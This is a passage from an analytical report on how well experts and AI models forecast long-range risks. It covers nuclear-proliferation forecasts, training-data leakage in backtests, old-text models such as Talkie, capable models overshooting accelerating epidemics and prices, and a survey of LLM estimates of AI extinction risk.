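Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the generalists and the rules at 10 and 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72% to the candidates that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to the ones that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. The specialists gave changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

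Scores get worse with time partly because more things happen in 25 years than in five. Skill, the measure hurricane forecasters use, is fairer. Relative to the true base rate, the proliferation specialists' skill fell from about two thirds at ten years to about half at 25, while skill on borders fell from about a third to about an eighth. These figures are rough because the table's figures are rounded, but some subjects seem to stay predictable for much longer than others.

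Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting secession. They suspect that one could reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether alliances or outside pressure could dissuade it. If so, the specialists' advantage came from knowing what to ask, and an AI system could probably learn to ask the same questions.

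### How far the record stretches

The evidence is thin. Only three countries became nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. They account for all five positive outcomes among the 42 questions, because the 1997 group answered questions about two of these countries again. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of question and period as separate results, though many concern the same country over overlapping years, so it probably makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is.

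A sceptic could also object that some questions were too easy, since any newspaper reader knew Sweden was not about to build a nuclear bomb. The specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the hard cases, which partly answers this objection. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that they biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The answer scale is a bigger problem for ranking catastrophes. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10% and were told to round anything below 5% to zero. Zero made up 65% of all answers. The study therefore can't show whether forecasters can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

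The 1997 group did answer one question about a possible catastrophe, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists have the better score so far. But the world may have been lucky, since even with a 5% risk of nuclear war each year, there would be a 28% chance of 25 years without one. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, at 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups' views of the next century hardly differ, so the scores don't help a funder choose between them.

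Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated their error curves to 50 and 100 years. The curves suggest that proliferation specialists would still beat a constant answer of 50% when forecasting a century ahead, while forecasts about borders would do no better than that answer just after 50 years. Beating a constant 50% is a low bar for rare events. Over 25 years, predicting that no country would go nuclear had an error score of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 for a constant 50%.

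The study also found that most people who started with a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, a mistake that a machine could easily correct. A constant 10% risk every five years adds up to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. The proliferation specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic.

### Why older predictions are hard to score

Other long-range records are hard to use. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that later helped pay for Tetlock's analysis, reviewed them in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* before the 25-year results were available. The funder found many old predictions but learned little from them.

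Many long-term forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Precise predictions can also be difficult to check. One prediction from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources researchers found had no figures for exactly that year.

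Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who was right half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with a simple rule or control group, so a long list of correct predictions may only mean that the forecaster chose easy ones. Nobody seems to have planned to check most of these forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided several of these problems by using defined terms, numerical probabilities and reciprocal scoring.

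Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, which was also hard to learn from. It admits that many of its staff's forecasts are too imprecise to score, because stating exactly what matters about a grant would take too much work. A government or funder that wants to know in 2050 whether its AI system ranked risks well would have to write down checkable forecasts now.

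### Why researchers can't simply test AI on the past

A researcher could test a model's 25-year forecasts without waiting 25 years by telling it that the year is 2001, asking what will happen by 2026, and scoring the answers. But the model may have learned the outcomes in training, and instructing it to ignore them doesn't work.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half. They told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% after it. For quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. Only a handful of those quarters had passed, so the 40% is imprecise, but the drop is far too large for chance alone to explain.

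A lower score in the period before October 2023 wouldn't have solved the problem because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, the model might just be imitating a worse forecaster. Once a model has seen the outcomes, its answers could reflect either memory or skill, and no amount of data from that period can separate the two. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested the same kind of instruction on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions, and found that it didn't work.

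Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, show how convincing a contaminated forecast can look. They gave the Chinese model Kimi-K2 a prompt dated 15 May 2005, which put the American interest rate at 3%, growth at 3.6% and inflation at 3.5%. They asked for the rate a year later and told the model not to use any knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi-K2 answered 5%, citing how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The Federal Reserve did raise the rate to 5%, on 10 May 2006. The reasoning is sensible, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether it produced the number or was added to justify a remembered one.

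Their test for this keeps the figures and the forbidden period the same but moves the date of the forecast to long after the model's release. A model that ignores later events should produce the same range of answers both times. None of the models they tested passed. But a careful forecaster might also answer differently on learning that decades had passed since their knowledge ended. A failed test is therefore a strong warning of leakage, not proof of it.

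Removing names and dates from the questions is not a reliable fix either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with every name, number, place and date blanked out. The model correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. The problem also affects judgements about risk, not just forecasts. A model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis may find a 2007 article on house prices more alarming than a reader in 2007 would have.

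### Other ways the answer gets in

Most AI forecasters also search the web, and limiting the search to old pages doesn't keep out later knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may be old, but the search engine ranks them using later information, which would give a large hint to a model being tested on its ability to foresee pandemics.

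The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher put the same question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by then. A model could therefore infer the answer from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one set of test questions, and 10% of another, had this kind of flaw.

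This problem would be worse for questions about catastrophe. A researcher can only test a model on questions about human extinction if the answer is "no", and a model can work that out without knowing anything about any hazard.

The safe way to test a model's forecasts is to ask only about events after its training ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) builds an archive that limits what a model can look up, but still requires test dates after the end of training, because no archive can remove what a model has learned. The published end date of training may also be off by a few months. With this method, a 25-year test of a model released today would finish in 2051, long after people had stopped using the model.

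### Talkie, a model from 1930

Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all modern knowledge from an AI and then asking it to forecast. Some researchers have tried to get the same result by training models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie, the largest such model when it appeared, on English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works that old are in the public domain in the United States.

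Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Its builders trained it on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The project's own listing, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, gives the same figures and includes a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web text.

The builders gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found each one. A language model works by assigning a probability to each next piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence. The surprise is

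−log₂(probability of the sentence) ÷ (length of the sentence in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter. If the model gives a 60-letter sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, its surprise is one bit per byte. Less predictable text gets a higher number.

Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that used 2,344 events from Wikipedia and included an ordinary modern model. Surprise rose around the historical models' cutoff dates but stayed flat for the modern model. The rise therefore reflects the limits of the old models' training text, not just the difficulty of describing later events in familiar words.

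### How later knowledge gets into old text

Levine and colleagues couldn't keep all later information out of Talkie's training text. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, a book from 1925 may come with a preface from 1960, and modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. The team trained a filter to catch anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie could still name the president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

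Luo and colleagues found another way later text can enter the training data when they built their own model, which was meant to learn only from text up to 1913. Libraries often date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began before 1913 can bring in volumes from decades later. The researchers traced their model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error.

They also measured how often such models could describe later events. The chat version of Talkie gave relevant information on 0.9% of events after 1930, but never with the correct year. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because the same model could describe just 53% of events from before 1931, which its training text was supposed to cover. A recall test will miss information that the model has learned but can't state, and that information could still affect a forecast.

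The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicted there would not be another world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But Talkie can also give details of the Second World War, so one answer that seems unaware of later events doesn't prove that the model has no information about them.

### Why surprise is not a forecast

Talkie's forecast also included a warning of possible conflict between China and Japan, and Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. This is not a clear success, because the forecast would have seemed right whether or not war came. It also listed Italy and Yugoslavia, and included the line that a spark might start a fire at any moment. The predictions of the 1960s were impossible to score because they were vague in the same way.

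The numbers on the surprise curve are not probabilities of events. A sentence can be surprising because it contains an unfamiliar name or a modern phrase, even if the event it describes was easy to foresee. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that style can determine the probability a model assigns to a long answer. A forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, as the proliferation specialists did with their 72% and 9%. The curve includes only events that happened, so it can't show whether Talkie would do the same.

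A researcher could get closer to a forecast by comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome. In an invented example, a model gives "Germany will be at war with France by 1945" a total surprise of 40 bits, and "Germany will be at peace with France until 1945" a total of 42 bits. The first sentence is then 2², or four times, as probable as the second. If we treat these as the only two possibilities, the model's forecast of war is 80%. Rewording either sentence could change the result, but the researcher could average over many wordings and calculate a Brier score.

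No published study appears to have scored Talkie or a similar model on dated forecasts. Levine and colleagues call their curve an early attempt and plan better tests, while Luo and colleagues list forecasting as future work. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, an article by historians in Active History, complains that Talkie's builders assert its predictive abilities without giving others the evidence to reproduce the experiment. The complaint about evidence is reasonable, but the builders' claims about prediction are modest, and Luo and colleagues have since released their own list of events for anyone to use.

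A poor score would be hard to interpret in any case, because Talkie is a weak model by current standards. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions, its chat version scored 22.6, while the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Talkie describes a 2026 in which steamships take ten days to cross between London and New York, about twice as long as the fastest liners took in 1930, which suggests that much of what it learned was already out of date by then. Modern models already know what happened, so researchers may not yet have a model that is capable enough to forecast without knowing the answers. Levine and colleagues hope to change this by training on over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

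Models with more recent cutoffs could be compared directly with people. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with one version for each year from 2000 to 2024, built mainly for financial research and with up to 4 billion parameters. Someone could put Tetlock's questions to the 2000 version and score its answers against the events of the following 25 years. But India and Pakistan had already tested their bombs by then, so North Korea would be the only new nuclear power left to predict.

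An earlier cutoff leaves more history to test forecasts against, but it may fall before some major risks were known. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and engineered pathogens and advanced AI came later. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster in 1930, ranking the dangers known at the time, would have left out most of those that people now rank highest.

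## Epidemics and bubbles: when more capable models misjudge extremes

Ranking risks by expected deaths requires estimates of severity as well as probability. ForecastBench can't show how well AI estimates severity because its questions have yes-or-no answers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast amounts instead, such as the number of measles cases in a state. The more capable models tended to make worse forecasts when an amount grew faster and faster and then stopped growing. This result matters for ranking because some of the most feared hazards grow in this way, though part of it may come from how the researchers scored the forecasts.

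### Scoring a forecast of a number

A *quantile forecast* gives values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. Merrill and colleagues asked for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. A forecaster whose 90% quantile for measles cases is 300 thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 300 cases.

The *pinball loss* is the penalty for a single quantile. For a 90% quantile, it is

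- 0.1 × (quantile − outcome) if the outcome is below the quantile,
- 0.9 × (outcome − quantile) if the outcome is above it.

With these weights, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the 90% quantile they believe. Raising the quantile by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty when the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.9 when the outcome is above it. These changes balance when outcomes fall below the quantile nine times as often as above it, which is what a 90% quantile means.

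Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. A bold forecaster with a 90% quantile of 1,000 incurs a loss of 0.1 × 900 = 90, while a cautious one with a quantile of 300 incurs a loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the question had only been whether there would be more than 50 cases, both could have answered "yes" with equal confidence and received the same Brier score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which DeepMind used to train its hurricane model, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

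CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *z* is the threshold, *y* is the outcome and *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is *z* or less. The term 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The bold forecaster gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding every number from 300 to 1,000. Each of those 700 steps adds at least 0.01 to the score, for a total of at least 7. Twice the average pinball loss over many quantiles nearly equals the CRPS, so researchers can use pinball losses to find which part of a forecast went wrong.

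### A strategy game with instant answers

The first test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), used Freeciv, a game about building civilisations. Computer-controlled civilisations play until turn 60, when the researchers stop the game and produce a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's cities, treasury, technologies and history. Models use the report to forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers then let the game continue and score the answers immediately. No model can have learned the outcomes in training. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about figures already in the report.

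Merrill and colleagues compared how 28 models ranked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard AI tests, with how they ranked by CRPS. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. It was +0.45 for yes-or-no questions about the same worlds.

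Most of the change came from the upper end of the forecasts. For quantities that often fall, such as treasuries and territory, the correlation for the 90% quantile dropped from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10% quantile hardly changed. All four of these quantities had negative correlations at 210 turns, though only the correlation for treasuries was statistically significant by itself. The two quantities that can't easily fall, technologies and overall score, had positive correlations.

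The lower quantiles were also poor. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantile, when only a tenth should have. Collapse was the normal outcome, with treasuries losing more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the worlds, but more capable models were no better at allowing for it.

It isn't clear whether people would do better. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about two worlds. Their average forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

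### Why noticing growth can make a forecast worse

Too much happens in a strategy game to isolate a cause, so Merrill and colleagues created 50 artificial epidemics using a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections rise faster and faster until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, then peak and decline. The researchers gave the language models the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and asked them to forecast up to 210 days ahead.

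The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, but it was +0.61 for a control set of series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. It was also positive when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't make more capable models less accurate.

Suppose an outbreak has 100 new cases a day and the number doubles every ten days, so that it is currently rising by about seven a day. A forecaster who extends that rise in a straight line expects about 1,600 daily cases after 210 days, while one who notices the doubling expects about 210 million. If the outbreak peaks and the true number is 1,000, the forecaster who understood the growth better makes a far larger error.

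Merrill and colleagues think this is what happened. More capable models detected the acceleration and raised their upper quantiles to follow it, while leaving their lower quantiles roughly where they were. Their forecasts became wider, so this isn't ordinary overconfidence. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never breaks, where extending the trend would presumably have worked well.

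### COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The same pattern appeared in real data. The table gives the main correlations between capability and accuracy, with 95% intervals that show how much the result depends on which models the researchers tested.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Artificial epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
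| Straight-line control | Up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

The house-price series ended in December 2005, shortly before the American housing market collapsed. The researchers chose house prices, COVID-19 and the hyperinflations because they knew the growth had stopped in each case. These tests can show that the problem exists outside a simulation, but not how often a user would encounter it.

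Merrill and colleagues' measles test is better on this point because it used weekly US case counts for every season from 1928 to 1962 that had enough data, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. Each model saw 12 weeks of rising cases and forecast the following 20. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse from 12 weeks on. The sample still makes this effect somewhat more likely to appear, since measles outbreaks normally peak and fade within the season.

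The researchers also counted closely related models as separate evidence when calculating the correlations. When they kept only one model from each release, the correlations strengthened to −0.68 for the game and −0.53 for measles. But leaving out Mistral's three models weakened the measles correlation to −0.20, which was no longer statistically significant.

Influenza didn't show the pattern. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent American series and +0.22 on severe outbreaks from 1919 to 1951, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues argue that flu doesn't grow explosively enough, since even the most explosive outbreaks had a typical overshoot of only about threefold. That is plausible, but flu outbreaks also accelerate and then break, so the explanation works only if the pattern requires some minimum amount of growth, which nobody has measured. The historical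 test also included only seven models, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

### Most measles forecasts were too low

The models mostly underestimated the measles outbreaks, although the paper's title, which says that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most, could suggest that such models usually predict too many cases. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes were below the models' 90% quantiles, instead of 90%, and only 10% were below their medians. More capable models had higher upper quantiles, which came closer to the right coverage and followed the worst peaks better.

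They could still get worse average scores because a few forecasts were far too high. A 90% quantile of one million for an outcome of 1,000 gets a penalty of 99,900, the same as the total for 111 forecasts that were each 1,000 cases too low. Three models had average scores above 100,000 at 16 weeks, while some of the best scored around 400.

Merrill and colleagues blame routine seasons, when few people caught measles and a raised upper quantile was much too high. But if 79% of outcomes exceeded the 90% quantile, overshooting can't have been the usual mistake, and the overshoots were probably rare but enormous.

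How much such mistakes should count is partly a choice. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that scores based on raw case counts penalise an overestimate of growth more than an equal underestimate. If two forecasters misjudge the daily growth rate by ε in opposite directions, the lower forecast's error after *t* days is e^(−ε*t*) times the higher one's. If each is wrong by one percentage point a day, the lower forecast's error after 210 days is about an eighth of the higher one's.

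Bosse and colleagues suggest also scoring the logarithms of the numbers, which measures errors as ratios. The table shows how both methods score a 90% quantile when the outcome is 100.

| 90% quantile | Penalty in cases | Penalty on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 2.07 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.23 |

When forecasts are scored in raw case counts, a 90th-percentile forecast that is ten times too high is penalised slightly more than one that is ten times too low, but on a log scale its penalty is only a ninth as large. When Bosse and colleagues rescored real COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the ranking of the forecasting models changed, and missing a downturn was penalised less. Merrill and colleagues scored the epidemics in raw cases, so their correlations might weaken or even change sign on a log scale.

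Raw counts are still better for a ranking by expected deaths, because that ranking adds up deaths, not their logarithms. A log scale is better for judging whether a model understands how an epidemic grows. The study's results are therefore more worrying for someone using a model's numbers to rank risks than for someone testing whether it understands epidemics.

Yes-or-no scoring hides the large overshoots. Merrill and colleagues turned the same measles forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, from low to high. More capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55 at 16 weeks. A higher upper quantile makes it easier to predict correctly that an outbreak will pass 1,000 cases, and the Brier score for that prediction doesn't depend on whether the forecast also gave some probability to a million cases.

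### Size and training in one family of models

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta lets others download. At each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, they tested a *base* model, trained only to continue text, and a version that had gone through *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. All four forecast the same 100 artificial epidemics. The table gives each version's median CRPS at 210 days (lower is better).

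| Size | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. It never did so for either model on series that grew in a straight line. There was no such increase in error for forecasts 16 days ahead.

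This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison across companies would be, because the researchers changed only size and post-training. But it covers one family of fairly old models, and Meta's post-training combined several steps that outsiders can't separate. Some companies may train their models in ways that avoid the problem.

### Telling the model what it is forecasting

Anyone asking an AI to rank pandemics would normally mention disease, so the tests with unlabelled numbers may exaggerate the problem. Merrill and colleagues repeated them with labels. Giving the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation also became positive for house prices, stayed negative but weakened for measles and the artificial epidemics, and didn't change for hyperinflation.

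The improvement on COVID-19 could come from memory. A model that knows the country and the date may recall how many people fell ill, just as GPT-4o recalled past economic growth. A separate measles test avoids this, because the prompt mentioned only a communicable disease, with no name, place or year. The correlation at 20 weeks still rose from −0.50 to −0.08, so even a little context seems to help at that distance. At 12 weeks it rose only from −0.49 to −0.39.

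In the hyperinflation test, the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in their forecasts. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)". It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped somewhat with house prices, but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

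### Do newer models still do this?

Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study. Most of the models that can reason at length before answering reasoned very little in the epidemic and price tests. More reasoning might not have helped, though. In the strategy game, the 11 models that reasoned by default showed a correlation of −0.56, stronger than the full group's, but with so few models it could be chance. When three of the most capable models repeated part of the measles test with more reasoning, their long-range scores barely changed.

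Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper or repeated its tests on newer models. The closest later study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 models for the same five quantiles in a modified version of Freeciv. All the models used reasoning, and they included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models forecast quantities better in all three settings, with correlations of +0.84, +0.67 and +0.92, even though the forecasts reached 60 to 300 turns ahead.

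These results are encouraging, but they don't show that newer models have overcome the problem. Li and colleagues scored treasuries and population on a log scale and limited how badly a model could score on any one type of quantity in a world. Both choices reduce the penalty for a huge overshoot. The positive correlations could come from better models, gentler scoring or both. Rescoring the same forecasts in raw numbers would help show which.

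*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numbers from the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search an archive of articles and had to give ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but for answers above 100,000, most models' ranges did so less than 65% of the time. This measure doesn't show how far off the misses were, so a model could improve on it and still make a few enormous overshoots.

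Li and colleagues also used Freeciv to test causal forecasts. They changed one thing in a saved game, such as the size of a treasury or how aggressive a leader was, and ran the game with and without the change. A perfect prediction of the effect scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. In the main setting all 11 models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and got the direction of the effect right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit as after a real one. If they did the same with real policies, their forecasts would lead a funder to think that almost any measure makes a big difference.

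### How an inflated extreme could change a ranking

None of these studies asked a model to rank hazards, so the consequence for ranking is an inference. Expected deaths are an average over all possible outcomes, and an unlikely extreme can dominate that average. In this invented example, two forecasters agree about everything except the worst case of an epidemic:

| Forecast | 90% chance of | 10% chance of | Expected deaths |
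|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate extreme | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 109,000 |
| Inflated extreme | 10,000 deaths | 10 million deaths | 1,009,000 |

A sudden hazard with 500,000 expected deaths, such as a large earthquake, ranks above the epidemic under the moderate forecast but below it under the inflated one. Both forecasters give a 10% chance of more than 50,000 deaths, so they would score the same on a yes-or-no question about that threshold.

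An AI system that extends accelerating trends too far could therefore rank fast-growing hazards, such as a new outbreak, above slow or sudden ones that deserve more attention. Sudden hazards such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact have no growth curve to extend. Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use scores that cover extreme outcomes. These would reveal the mistake, but only on questions whose outcomes become known.

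Forecasts can also be too low, as most of the measles forecasts were. Human and AI forecasters have recently underestimated progress in AI, where growth hasn't stopped, and a forecaster who always expected trends to break would have done even worse there. A funder could ask the model for two estimates of each fast-growing hazard, one assuming growth continues and one assuming the trend breaks, and for the probability of a break. If the hazard ranks first only when growth continues, its rank depends on that probability, which people can then examine and debate.

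## 241 language models asked for the risk of extinction from AI

Merrill and colleagues could check models' forecasts against real epidemics and house prices. Nobody can do that for human extinction, but a language model will still give a probability when asked. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about the risk from AI and got similar answers from most of them. AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed far more. The models' agreement may be no stronger as evidence than one or two independent opinions.

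### The survey

Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked each model for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question specifies no date and comes word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for the probability, chose the most likely main cause from four options, and briefly explained its answer.

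The models came from 33 developers, and Kauk reached them all through one commercial service. Many models have settings for how long they reason before answering. Kauk asked each model five times at every available setting and gave none of them web access. The survey took 3,330 calls and cost about $35.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
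| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's figure is an average over five runs, while each researcher answered once, so the table makes the models look a little more alike than they are. Based on how much the answers varied between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure. The researchers also answered three years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI, so the difference in spread is more informative than the difference in level.

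More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and found that a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Estimates from newer models varied less but weren't higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones.

Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, but it raised the top of their ranges. Compared with medium reasoning, the top was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

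In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Competitive pressure accounted for 10%, accidents inside organisations for 1% and malicious use for almost none. The wording of the question may have favoured loss of control, because it counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, and losing control of AI is close to disempowerment by definition. If asked only about extinction, more models might have chosen malicious use, which includes engineered pathogens.

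### How many opinions is that?

How much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. The two are equal when

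*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This *m* is the effective number of independent estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent estimates (241 ÷ 121).

| Correlation between errors | 3 models count as | 241 models count as | Limit for any number of models |
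|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 241 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Nobody can measure the correlation between models' errors on questions about extinction, since that requires knowing the right answers. The 0.5 is therefore only an illustration, but measurements on other questions suggest it isn't too high. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

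Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. It measures error as the difference between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome, so a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error, even those who judged the odds correctly. Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided this problem by asking 15 small models for quantities that have definite values but that people can only estimate roughly. Errors from different models still had a correlation of 0.59, which would make 241 models equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

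Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more often when both are accurate. The newer models in Kauk's study may agree more closely because they are better, because they share more training text, or both.

The narrow range of answers can also give a false impression of precision. The margin of error on the models' average would be about 0.6 percentage points either way if their errors were independent, but about 9 points, almost as large as the estimate, if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The range doesn't show how correlated the errors are, because a shared mistake moves all the answers together.

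Even the 9 points don't include any bias that all the models share. Spiro's three models all overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main test, all 15 models gave estimates that were too high on average, and combining them didn't reduce that bias. A bias of that size could account for the whole 10% estimate for AI risk, though neither result shows that the estimate is too high.

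Researchers also read the same papers and influence one another. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers would count as about five independent ones. That is still more than the models would count as, and the researchers' answers at least show how much they disagree. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans.

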